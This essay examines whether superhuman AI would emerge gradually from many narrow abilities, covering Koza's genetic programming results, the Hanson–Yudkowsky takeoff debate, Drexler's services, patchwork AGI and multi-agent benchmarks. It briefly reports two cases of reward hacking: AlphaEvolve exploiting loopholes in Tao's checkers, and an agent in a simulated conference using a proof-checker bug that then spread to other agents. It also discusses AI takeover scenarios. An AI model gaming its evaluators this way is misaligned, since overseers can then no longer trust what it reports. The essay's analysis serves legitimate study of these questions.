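- E. It is at least as good as the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people have made steady improvements.
- F. It is at least as good as a result that its field considered an achievement at the time of discovery.
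- G. It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field.
- H. It wins or holds its own in a regulated competition against people or programs written by people.

In *Definition of "Human-Competitive"* (2003), a page on his work, Koza stressed that the criteria are independent of the field of AI, so a result can't qualify merely because AI researchers find it interesting.

The criteria exclude toy problems, but "human-competitive" is a much lower bar than "superhuman". Matching an invention from 1917 and producing a brand-new one both satisfy criterion A, and the label does not distinguish between them. A soccer program qualified under criterion H by finishing in the middle of a field of 34 human-written entries. Criterion G requires someone to judge whether a problem is indisputably difficult, and a robot-control circuit on Koza's 2004 list qualifies under that criterion alone.

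None of the eight criteria measures how much help the machine had, so Koza used a second measure, the A/I ratio. It compares what the artificial part of a system delivers with the human intelligence that people put in to get it. *Human-competitive machine intelligence by means of genetic programming* (Koza, 2000) lists "high A/I ratio" among its keywords, and Koza's later claim of "high-return" machine intelligence expresses the same idea. Deep Blue's results took a great deal of human intelligence, because a team spent years building chess knowledge and special hardware into it. Koza's system, by contrast, produced a filter from a list of electronic components and a specification.

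The ratio is a good idea, but it has no unit. Nobody has a scale for comparing an evolved circuit with an afternoon spent writing a fitness measure, so in practice the ratio is a way of asking how much credit the person deserves.

### The tally

By the end of 2003 Koza had counted 36 human-competitive results. Of these, 21 matched or infringed previously patented inventions, and two were new inventions that he considered patentable. In 2010 he counted at least 76, from many research groups, in fields including quantum computing, antennas, lenses, game playing, protein analysis and software repair. From 2004 the field's main annual conference gave awards for such work, and 31 of the 76 had won one.

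The two new inventions were improved controllers for industrial equipment, and they led to a United States patent in January 2005. Popular Science called this one of the first patents granted to a nonhuman designer, though the named inventors were Martin Keane, Koza and Matthew Streeter.

Koza linked the growth of the list to computing power, using the 28 results that his own group produced on five successive computers.

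| Computer | Years in use | Speed (first = 1) | Human-competitive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 |
| 64 transputers | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 |
| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 |
| 70 Alpha processors | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 |
| 1,000 Pentium II processors | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 |

The number of results did not rise steadily from one machine to the next, but the group used the machines for different lengths of time, and Koza gave more weight to the quality of results than to their number. The first machine solved toy problems. Later ones produced results that did not involve patents, then twentieth-century patented inventions, then inventions patented after 2000. The two new controllers came from a run of almost 29 days on the largest machine, while runs usually took three or four days. Including that run, the computing used to produce a result had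 grown about 130,000-fold.

So five tenfold increases in computing produced roughly five steps in quality. That resembles Murphy's Counterpoint, the logarithmic law that Vinge cited. The comparison is loose because the steps have no common unit, but the record looks much more like gradual accumulation than an explosion.

### Koza's forecast

Koza predicted in 2010 that more computing power would bring "an increasing flow" of human-competitive results, and more impressive ones. If computers kept doubling in capacity every 18 months, a run that took 80 hours would take 48 minutes after ten years and about half a minute after twenty. (He wrote 48 seconds for the last figure, but 0.01 per cent of 80 hours is 29.)

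Koza's table gives the forecast less support than he suggested. It dates 16 results to 2005 and only 15 to the four years from 2006 to 2009. A single project on lenses accounts for six of the 2005 results, and he may not yet have known about some recent work. But even if the lenses count as one result, 2005 has 11, and no later year has more than five. Computers kept getting faster throughout those years, so hardware was probably not the only limit on the number of results.

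The choice of projects also affects the count. Koza's group took on new research only if success would let them argue that the result was competitive with human work. That was a sensible way to avoid toy problems, but it means the list shows successes on promising targets. It doesn't show how often the method failed or what share of all engineering problems it could handle.

### From the list to the singularity

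Koza does not appear to have written about the singularity by name, or about what his results might mean for war or for society at large. The 2010 survey never mentions it. He did list the spontaneous emergence of self-replicating and self-improving entities among his research interests, but his forecast is about designs, and nothing in it describes machines surpassing people in general. The step from his results to an accumulation account of the singularity is therefore an inference that other people may draw. It might go like this:

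1. In many separate fields, a machine has produced work that passes tests designed for people.
2. The same procedure worked in all of them, with new ingredients and a new fitness measure each time.
3. The cost of running the procedure falls as computers get cheaper.
4. So the list of tasks on which machines match people will lengthen, and the quality of their results will rise.
5. If it lengthens until it covers nearly everything people do, machines will have surpassed human intelligence without any one result having been the turning point.

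Koza asserted something close to the first four steps. The fifth is the inference, and most of the difficulty is in establishing its "if" condition, because a list can grow forever without covering everything. A hundred designs for filters and lenses don't obviously add up to a machine that can decide which filter people need. Whether separate abilities combine into general intelligence is a further question.

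The list is some evidence against the threshold account. Good's argument treats designing machines as one activity, but Koza's results cover separate parts of it. His group evolved amplifiers, voltage references, converters between analog and digital signals, and a logic gate of a kind that Texas Instruments patented in 1971, all parts of electronic machines. These results suggest that the ability to design a better computer might arrive one component at a time.

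A defender of the threshold could answer that none of the results on the list improved genetic programming itself, and that the increases in speed came from buying or building larger computers. The defender could also point to the second step and argue that if one procedure works in every field, the important event is the arrival of a good enough general procedure, and the separate results are only consequences of it.

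### Does the simulator do the work?

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist best known for the idea of smart contracts, has objected that evolved designs depend on accurate simulators. Evolution needs a score for every candidate, and it would be impractical to build and test 22 million telescope eyepieces. In Koza's work the scores came from the simulators SPICE and KOJAC, which are based on generations of physics and engineering.

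Koza's remarks support much of this. He wrote that simulators used most of the computer time for most of the results on his list, and he named good simulators among the conditions in which the method works best. He was proud that the descriptions of lenses came straight from a standard file format, with no laws of optics and no rules of thumb from lens designers. That is true of the descriptions, but the laws of optics were built into the simulator, KOJAC.

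The results are still real. Human lens designers use simulators too, and some evolved designs that scored well in simulation have worked when built. Jason Lohn, a computer scientist at NASA with no background in antennas, evolved an antenna for a space mission. It looked to him like a bent paper clip, but in a test chamber a prototype delivered the combination of wide bandwidth and wide beam that the mission required.

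Szabo's point does limit where the list of human-competitive results can grow. Electronics, optics and antennas have reliable simulators that take little compute, but nobody has a simulator of comparable quality for a disease, a marriage or a war. If superhuman ability accumulates by this route, it should arrive earlier in fields where a computer can check the answer than in fields where answers have to be tested in the real world.

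### The human work in the fitness measure

A related worry is that the person who writes the fitness measure has already done much of the thinking. Writing the measure for one of Koza's industrial controllers required knowing what goes wrong with controllers. The measure had ten parts. Eight tested the controller on different versions of the equipment and different sizes of signal, with a penalty ten times heavier once the output overshot its target by more than 2 per cent. Another tested an extreme spike, and the last discouraged very rapid changes in the control signal.

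Evolution also selects designs only for the qualities included in the fitness measure. One filter run scored circuits on their area as well as their behavior. The best circuit to meet the specification in generation 25 had 16 capacitors and inductors and an area of about 1,775 units. By generation 138, the run had produced one with eight parts and an area of 359. To get filters unlike Campbell's, Koza had to add a term to the measure that penalized resemblance to known designs.

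The best reply is that specifying a result is usually easier than achieving it. Far more people can say what a good eyepiece should do than can design one. Researchers can also reuse a fitness measure with small changes, and build an amplifier or a thermometer from the same components. The A/I ratio may be modest for the first circuit, but it improves with each later one.

The reply does not address who chooses the problem. Popular Science used the car as an example: even with an invention machine, somebody has to want a horseless carriage before one can be invented. Koza hoped to evolve a product that would succeed in the marketplace, but he still had to find out for himself what people would pay for.

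### Why nobody evolved a word processor

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, raised the most damaging objection in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018). He reviewed the results of evolutionary computing and observed that nobody was evolving non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He considered several explanations and concluded that the problem's computational complexity was the cause.

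If a program has 20 slots and each can hold any of ten ingredients, there are 10²⁰ possible programs. With 40 slots there are 10⁴⁰. Selection can search a space this large only when partial solutions score better than nothing, so that it can improve them step by step. The filter is unusually well suited to this because one rung filters a little and two rungs filter more, whereas half of a payroll program usually does nothing.

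Koza could reply that subroutines slow the growth in effort, and that his computers had very little processing power. He estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. The runs that matched the patented circuits took about 10¹⁷ processor cycles each, which by that estimate is less than two minutes of one brain's work. He assumed 10¹² neurons, around ten times too many, and a cycle is not quite an operation, so the true figure could be quite different. It was not absurd to expect more from a machine a million times faster.

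Still, the 2005–2009 figures suggest that faster computers alone were not enough, and one of the last entries on Koza's list points to a way around the problem. In 2009 Stephanie Forrest, Claire Le Goues and two colleagues won the top award for a system that evolved repairs for faulty software. It started from a mostly working program that people had written, so it only had to search for small changes.

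### When language models write the mutations

Koza's mutations and crossovers were random, and nearly all of them made a program worse. A language model trained on a great deal of human code can suggest changes that a programmer might try. In 2023 Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind used such a model in a system called FunSearch. The model proposed new versions of a program, an evaluator ran and scored them, and the best ones went back to the model as examples to improve on.

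One of FunSearch's problems concerned cap sets, collections of points on a grid with three positions per dimension in which no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions the largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found a program that builds one with 512. People had written most of that program, and the language model rewrote only the part that decides which point to add next.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, could change whole files of code instead of one short function. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of cases and beat it in about a fifth.

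AlphaEvolve also sped up one part of the code for training Gemini, the family of language models that powered it, by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by about 1 per cent. This was a small feedback loop of a kind that nothing on Koza's list had produced.

Using language models addresses much of Yampolskiy's objection, because the search no longer starts from random code or moves at random. But the models draw on an enormous amount of human work, which makes the A/I ratio harder to apply. If I includes all the human writing used to train the model, it is vast. If it includes only what a user supplies for one problem, which is closer to what Koza had in mind, it can be a few lines of instructions and a scoring program.

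AlphaEvolve still needs a scoring program, and DeepMind named this need for an automatic evaluator as the system's main limitation. In late 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao, who had tested AlphaEvolve on dozens of problems with three co-authors, reported that it was good at finding loopholes in the scoring. One task was to place points at exactly equal distances from one another, and the checker allowed a tiny rounding error. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, so the distances between them were close to zero and passed as equal. Tao's group had to work hard to write checkers that it couldn't exploit.

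## Other accounts in which superhuman ability is assembled from many parts

Koza's list shows machines matching people at one design task after another, but not how these separate results would combine into something more capable than a person. Several economists and computer scientists have proposed mechanisms, usually some form of trade or division of labour. They disagree about whether the parts would be agents with their own interests, and even more about how long the process would take.

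### Hanson's economy of small insights

The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It makes tools that help improve its other tools, and it keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. He thought anyone who expected a small AI project to improve itself in private and then take over the world should offer a similar justification.

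The nearest real case Hanson knew was the engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had the right idea long before most of his field, and a skilled team to pursue it, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have changed this, because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who make and use them.

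Hanson based his larger picture on economic history. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he wrote that overall growth has sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times in the last few million years, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Growth was roughly exponential between these jumps, and dozens of other factors came and went without causing one. He thinks better ways to share innovations were the main cause of the jumps, and that the gains spread more equally each time.

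Hanson expects another jump in the growth rate. In 2008 he suggested that the economy might double every month. World output growing at 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double, so this would be a speed-up of almost 300-fold. His account therefore combines many contributors with a sudden change in the growth rate, and he doubts only that one project would capture the gains.

### Yudkowsky's reply, and who was right

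Yudkowsky thought that past growth was a poor guide because scientists, though they build on earlier science, use the same kind of brain as the first farmers. An AI that rewrote its own code would also improve its ability to make further improvements. He accepted that a smaller change, such as a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, might merely shorten the economy's doubling time to about seven years. But he saw no reason to expect the same growth rate from every possible invention.

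Hanson replied that this was a new and untested theory, whereas economists had spent decades studying what makes growth speed up. He also drew a prediction from it. If changes to the improver matter most, then within human history the big jumps should have come with writing and science. On his own count they came with farming and industry. (Science did arrive shortly before industry, so the record is less clear than he would like.)

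They also disagreed about whether one project's advances would spread to its rivals. Hanson argued that one competitor pulls far ahead when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and that the gap shrinks when rivals can copy one another, follow common standards or trade parts. Yudkowsky expected AI systems with different designs to have great difficulty exchanging what they had learned, so improvements would stay with whoever made them. Hanson expected the designs to converge, as new technologies usually do after an early period of great variety.

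*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 retrospective, compared such predictions with what had happened since and judged that Hanson had done a little better. Most AI developers had settled on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer, so improvements for language could also help with speech or images. Hanson also did better on hardware. Yudkowsky had guessed that a human-level mind could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even one from 1996, but progress since 2012 had depended on vast amounts of computing power.

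Yudkowsky won on other points. Hanson had thought that Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, was promising, and he had considered computer copies of human brains slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to come first. Some readers also disputed the verdict on sharing, because developers mostly train each new system from scratch and merging the knowledge in two language models seems to require a shared starting point.

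The convergence on one design is awkward for Hanson too. He admired Cyc because he expected intelligence to need an enormous stock of content, gathered piece by piece, and that view gives no reason to expect a single design that learns many skills from ordinary text. His prediction about sharing has still held up better than Yudkowsky's, but human researchers have done most of the sharing so far, and Yudkowsky's main claim was about what happens after machines take over the work.

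### Hall's accountant

In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007) asked what a machine would need to improve itself without limit. Programs that tried had always eventually stopped improving, and Hall thought that genetic programming, Koza's method, had the same limit. Individual people also get stuck, because anyone can become set in their ways. Science as a whole keeps progressing because its members have different biases, and sooner or later one of those biases fits the part of reality under study. Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement would require a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and that any takeoff would therefore be slower.

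Part of his reasoning now looks wrong. He expected early human-level AIs to work as secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. But programming was one of the first skilled jobs that AI could do well, and it is the one that matters most for improving AI. Genewein and colleagues' list of feats from 2026 includes the translation of 500,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in less than two weeks.

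In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009), Hall asked whether a machine gains more by improving itself alone or by specialising and trading. He assumed that about 30,000 people were working on AI and that together they improved it as fast as computer hardware improved, roughly 59 per cent a year. One researcher's share is about 0.002 per cent a year, so a human-level AI working only on itself would need about 35,000 years to double its ability. It would do far better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware, because it would then benefit from everyone else's research.

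The AI might get better at making chips, but so would the chip companies, so the point at which it would do better to make its own keeps moving away. Hall found that his conclusion held even if the AI reinvested everything it had and 300 researchers were enough to keep the trend going, each contributing 0.2 per cent a year.

To find an upper limit, Hall imagined that all 30,000 researchers resigned in favour of AI copies and spent their old salaries on renting servers. Cheaper hardware and better software would each expand the workforce at the rate of Moore's law (the steady doubling of computing power). The workforce would grow 3.3-fold every year and equal about 5 billion people after ten years. Hall considered this the fastest possible self-improvement "given current realities", and thought bottlenecks would probably keep the real rate lower.

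The real rate is already higher. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient software cut the cost of running a given AI workload at least fourfold a year, and they think the automation of AI research has only just begun.

Hall's case for trade is stronger than his case for a speed limit, but it assumes a single AI with the ability of one person and a market that sells the best improvements. A company that owned all 30,000 copies would have the whole field's research in-house. If it also kept its newest system off the market, its rivals could not catch up by buying it. The accountant argument is therefore much more convincing against a lone machine in a basement than against a dominant company.

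### Drexler's services

Hanson and Hall both imagined AIs that earn money and make decisions. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thought such AIs were unnecessary. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task. Some of these services would write code, design chips or test other services, speeding up the development of later ones. AI would improve AI without any single agent improving itself. AlphaEvolve's contribution to training Gemini is a small example of this.

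The services could still be superhuman. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) gives the example of strategy services that run presidential campaigns or large companies far better than any person could. The campaign service could not design a rocket, just as Photoshop cannot run a spreadsheet. The reviewer's best argument for separate services is an analogy with physical technology. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but engineers could build the car, the crane and the gun separately, and each does its job better than the body can.

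The analogy is weaker for thinking than for lifting. A crane's strength is no use to a car, but a service that runs election campaigns would need knowledge of law, money, language and rivals' motives, most of which would also help it run a company. A service with such a broad job is hard to confine to that job. Drexler's account works best where tasks share little knowledge, or where a specialist is much cheaper to run than a generalist.

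### A patchwork of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) builds on Drexler's idea and centres on the argument about cost. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that can do any task people routinely do. Its "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that this ability may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone.

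They give the example of a financial report. One agent takes the assignment and divides it up. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results. The group can do financial analysis even if no member can. (By late 2026, one capable agent with the right tools could do all of these jobs, so the example explains the mechanism better than it shows the need for it.)

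They argue that the most capable general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for systems that send each task to the right one. Shared communication standards then let agents find and use one another's skills. How soon general ability appears would depend partly on how cheaply firms can fit agents into their work.

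Ability could grow gradually or suddenly under this account. Skills might build up slowly across the network, but a better orchestrator, the program that divides up the work, could also suddenly let the existing agents do far more together without any of them getting smarter. In that case, the accumulation of parts would have a threshold of its own.

A patchwork might also escape notice, because nobody would have a single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve, across a wide enough range of subjects. If some members were human specialists, the group would count as AGI only in a weaker sense, and only if the AI agents still set the goals and coordinated the work.

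### Four routes beyond human level

The patchwork hypothesis is about reaching human-level ability. Genewein and colleagues, also at DeepMind, asked what might come after it. Their standard for superintelligence is high. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They describe four ways to get there from human-level AI:

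- **Scaling.** Developers keep increasing computing power, model size and data. The main uncertainty is how much ability each increase buys.
- **New paradigms.** Researchers replace today's methods with something quite different, which is almost impossible to forecast.
- **Collectives.** Many human-level agents form something like a fully automated company or market, and the whole group becomes superintelligent.
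- **Recursive improvement.** AI speeds up AI research. This could produce an explosion, or it could fizzle out.

These pathways can happen in parallel, and progress on one may help the others. The third is an accumulation account and the fourth includes Good's intelligence explosion, so the report treats the two ideas as compatible, though people usually present them as rivals.

It also describes a form of recursive improvement that only a group can have. Specialisation saves resources, the saved resources support a larger group, and a larger group can specialise further. Human societies grew more capable in this way. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to hunt or farm for his food.

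But Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, because the members are commonly copies of one general model with different instructions. The group gains mostly from working in parallel. This is a problem for Drexler's account and for the patchwork hypothesis, which both rely on parts that differ. If this stays true, the collective will resemble many copies of one system more than a market of specialists.

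Millions of human-level copies running much faster than people could outperform any human organisation, even if no copy was cleverer than a person. Better coordination would help too, since an AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly, without layers of managers. The strongest argument for the collective route is that it does not require individual systems to keep improving. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, suspects that models trained on human writing can't form fundamentally new concepts. Even if he is right, a large collective might get far beyond what one person can do.

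A group also passes on bad ideas quickly. The report describes an experiment in which agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick soon spread to others. Some agents warned their peers, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. Hanson was right that leaks stop one member from keeping an advantage, but the ideas that leak are not always improvements.

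### Gradual and still very fast

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued that it is usually easier to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many people are trying to build a machine that would transform the economy, somebody will first build one that is almost as good and almost as valuable. This account does not depend on agents, markets or specialisation. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he wrote that the disagreement over takeoff speed is mostly about what happens before powerful AGI exists, because he expects weaker AI to have "radically transformed the world" by then.

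He also proposed a test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, about six times the usual rate, so even a "slow" takeoff would bring the fastest growth in history. Christiano expected years, not months or decades, to pass between AI that could bring 50 per cent annual growth and AI that could bring 100 per cent. On Bostrom's scale, which AI Impacts lists alongside Christiano's test, a takeoff that lasts years is moderate and a slow one lasts decades or centuries.

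Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports a similar forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson. He estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that clearly superhuman systems would follow within another year.

Writers who favor accumulation disagree with one another about speed as much as they disagree with Yudkowsky. Hall thought that research capacity could not grow much faster than threefold a year, while Hanson expected the whole economy to double every month. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, larger investment and more efficient software, already grows about tenfold a year, but they leave open how much this increases ability. Christiano, though labeled a gradualist, still saw about a one-in-three chance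 of a fast takeoff, according to Astral Codex Ten.

They would also look for different warning signs. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson suggests tracking the automation of American jobs as a possible measure of AI progress. Christiano looks at total output. Yudkowsky expects neither to give much warning. In his main scenario, the economy grows at about 5 per cent a year until a superhuman AI suddenly kills everyone.

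*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains a weakness in Christiano's test. AI can improve steadily and still have little effect on total output until just before it dominates. Suppose AI makes up 0.01 per cent of an economy and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. If total output starts at 100, it reaches 103 after one year, 107 after two, 119 after three, 213 after four and 1,116 after five. The first one-year doubling begins early in the fourth year, when output is only about a quarter higher than it was four years earlier. The takeoff therefore fails Christiano's test, even though AI grew at a constant rate throughout.

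The same economy would pass if the AI sector only tripled every year. The test therefore measures how fast AI's contribution grows, but Christiano's argument about slightly worse versions only gives a reason to expect smooth growth.

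## Do narrow abilities add up to general intelligence?

Koza's designs, Drexler's services and the patchwork of agents lead to superhuman intelligence only if separate abilities combine into something general. Some people think general intelligence is just a large enough collection of narrow abilities. Others think it needs a particular ingredient, and that adding more abilities won't produce it without that ingredient. The two views are hard to tell apart from outside, because gradual improvement in separate abilities can also produce an abrupt change in the whole system.

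### How gradual parts make an abrupt whole

Suppose a task has 20 steps and one wrong step ruins it. If a machine gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it completes the task 12 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 20). At 99 per cent per step it succeeds 82 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it succeeds 98 per cent of the time.

If a machine's error rate per step halves every year, from 20 per cent to 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25, its success rate on a 20-step task that allows no errors rises from 1 per cent to 12, 36, 60 and 78. The length of task it completes half the time grows without a leap, roughly doubling every year from 3 steps to 7, 14, 27 and 55.

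Genewein and colleagues note that some of the sudden abilities researchers have reported in language models may be artefacts of the choice of measure. But for a customer who needs all 20 steps of a task done, the machine has still gone from useless to useful.

The calculation assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, but real machines are more uneven. *CFAgentBench* (2026) tested AI agents on forty office jobs in construction finance. The best agent, DeepSeek-V3.1, did 67 per cent of the jobs correctly on a single attempt and 38 per cent correctly on all five attempts. If it had had the same 67 per cent chance on every job, the second figure would have been about 14 per cent. So the agent did some jobs reliably and repeatedly failed at others.

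A weak link is the worst-performing necessary part of a process, and it limits the output of the whole. Suppose general intelligence needs ten modules, each doing one kind of task, and one more module reaches human level every year. The share of modules at human level rises by ten percentage points a year, but a measure that scores the whole by its worst module stays below human level for nine years and reaches it in the tenth.

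Anyone who watched only the weak-link measure would see a threshold, and might mistake the tenth module for a special ingredient when it was only the last to arrive. A true special ingredient would improve the other nine modules whenever it came. By the tenth year, the early modules would also have had years to go beyond human level, which is why Genewein and colleagues expect the first human-level general system to be superhuman at many tasks.

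### General models and specialist systems

For most of the history of AI, each system was good at one thing. Deep Blue played chess, DeepMind's AlphaGo played the board game Go, and its AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins. Nobody got general ability by joining these systems together. A computer running all three could play two games and predict protein shapes, but it would still need something else to work out which program, if any, suited a new problem.

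The broadest systems today came from large language models, which learn to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, noted that engineers first developed the technique to rate candidate sentences in speech recognition and translation software. He thought the models had superhuman breadth but little depth, and saw no reason to consider them a major step towards the singularity. Two years later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reported that one model matched or outperformed experts in about half of cases, on tasks from more than 40 occupations. These systems were broad first and gained depth later, whereas one would expect the reverse order if general ability came from combining specialized systems.

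Researchers have also compared general models with specialised ones in the specialised models' own fields. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which tests reasoning about real experiments, four science models averaged 25.0 per cent, compared with 37.3 per cent for 24 general models. Most medical models in *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* failed to beat several general ones. According to the study, the models also differed in age and scale, so the result can't show that medical training is useless.

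Other comparisons show that specialist training can be very useful. *FrontierMat* (2026) found that extra training on materials science raised a small open model's score from 36.7 per cent to 55.4, level with the much more powerful GPT-6 Astra at 53.7. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma, beat much larger general models on medical images, and that its 4B version cost a five-hundredth as much to run as the most expensive model in the comparison. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5 per cent, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2. It did best on precise classification and recall, but fell well behind the leading general models on open-ended work such as planning a patient's care.

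But the specialist models that did well were general models with further training. Gemma had learned language and a good deal of reasoning before its medical training. These results show that specialising a general system is useful, but they are not evidence that narrow systems can be combined into a general one.

The record favours a single source of general ability, namely one broad training method, but that doesn't mean general ability arrives at a single moment. Genewein and colleagues report that gains in the efficiency of these methods came largely from many small changes, with only a few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. Later stages of training, on curated data and artificial tasks, have begun to take more computing than the original word prediction. Genewein and colleagues also describe a fairly broad consensus that today's methods still lack something that human-level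 intelligence needs, such as the ability to go on learning after training. If that consensus is right, one of the missing abilities could be the last obstacle to human-level intelligence.

### What assembly adds to a general model

Giving a model tools is the simplest way to combine narrow abilities. A language model that makes arithmetic mistakes can write a short program to do the calculation. If an error-free tool handles ten of the 20 steps in the earlier example, a machine that is 90 per cent reliable on each of the others succeeds 35 per cent of the time instead of 12. The tool is entirely narrow, but the general model has to decide when to use it.

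Another form is routing, which sends each task to whichever model does it best. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) found that no model led on every kind of task in mid-2026, but the best single model still averaged 97.6 per cent of the top score across fourteen benchmarks. A perfect router would gain the remaining 2.4 points with only two models. If the leading models were specialists, a router would gain far more.

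### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The most striking case for the view that narrow abilities add up to general intelligence is a mathematical proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI showed that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how its agents found the proof.

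1. On 1 September the company set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems and a few others. Some groups tried to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations always behave smoothly, and others tried to prove the opposite.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours.
3. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.
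4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used the coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group, and passed these on.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the launch. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version for the proof checker Lean.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on the Navier–Stokes problem. That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they did most of their work separately. Across all the problems they produced 300 billion tokens, which the software developer Simon Willison priced at 15 million dollars at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work would cost 6.5 million dollars. This is consistent with the "millions of dollars" that executives mentioned to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's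 historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in about a hundred years of agent time, far more than a single agent could in a week. But the case is limited evidence that narrow abilities add up to general intelligence. All the agents ran on the same general model, which OpenAI replaced with a further trained version along the way, so they were copies rather than specialists. OpenAI also began the effort because that model had just shown a leap in ability. Its staff chose the problems and decided when to share ideas between groups. Scientific American reports that the proof used a method similar to one that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been pursuing, though OpenAI denies having seen their work.

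OpenAI did not report how far 10,000 copies would have got without exchanging messages. That comparison would separate the benefit of working together from the benefit of making many attempts.

### Teams against single agents

Many published comparisons set a team of agents against one agent that makes a single attempt. *PACE* (2026) warns that this mixes up the effects of cooperation and extra tries. If one agent solves a problem 60 per cent of the time, at least one of three agents working independently will solve it 94 per cent of the time. With a reliable way to recognise the right answer, the group would score far higher than the single agent without any cooperation. A fair test gives both sides the same computing budget.

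In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran 260 tests comparing a single AI agent with four kinds of agent team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same limit on total reasoning rounds. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 0.631, 81 per cent higher than the single agent's 0.349. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, which scored 0.568. Agents that worked independently scored 0.170, which was 70 per cent lower.

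The run records show why the results differed. Financial research splits easily, since one agent can read regulatory filings while another reads the news. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. The team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, even though every agent could already see the inventory, and used its budget on messages. Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks alone.

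Kim and colleagues also estimated how much computation was wasted because mistakes spread between agents. The factor was 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for teams whose coordinator checked results, but the share of tasks that failed rose only 1.1- to 1.3-fold. Checking can still help in long tasks. If each step of a 20-step task is 90 per cent reliable, the whole task succeeds 12 per cent of the time. A checker that catches and repairs nine errors in ten raises those figures to 99 and 82 per cent.

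*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* found no clear benefit from dividing work into roles. Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) gave a small model the roles of planner, executor and critic, and refined the instructions for each. They used the same number of model calls to refine a single agent's instructions. On 134 household tasks in a text simulation, the team succeeded 76.9 per cent of the time and the single agent 75.4 per cent. The team solved nine tasks that the single agent missed and missed seven that it solved, so chance could easily explain the gap. The team also used 1.8 times as many calls per task. The refinement left the planner and critic with no special instructions. A larger model might have benefited more from the roles.

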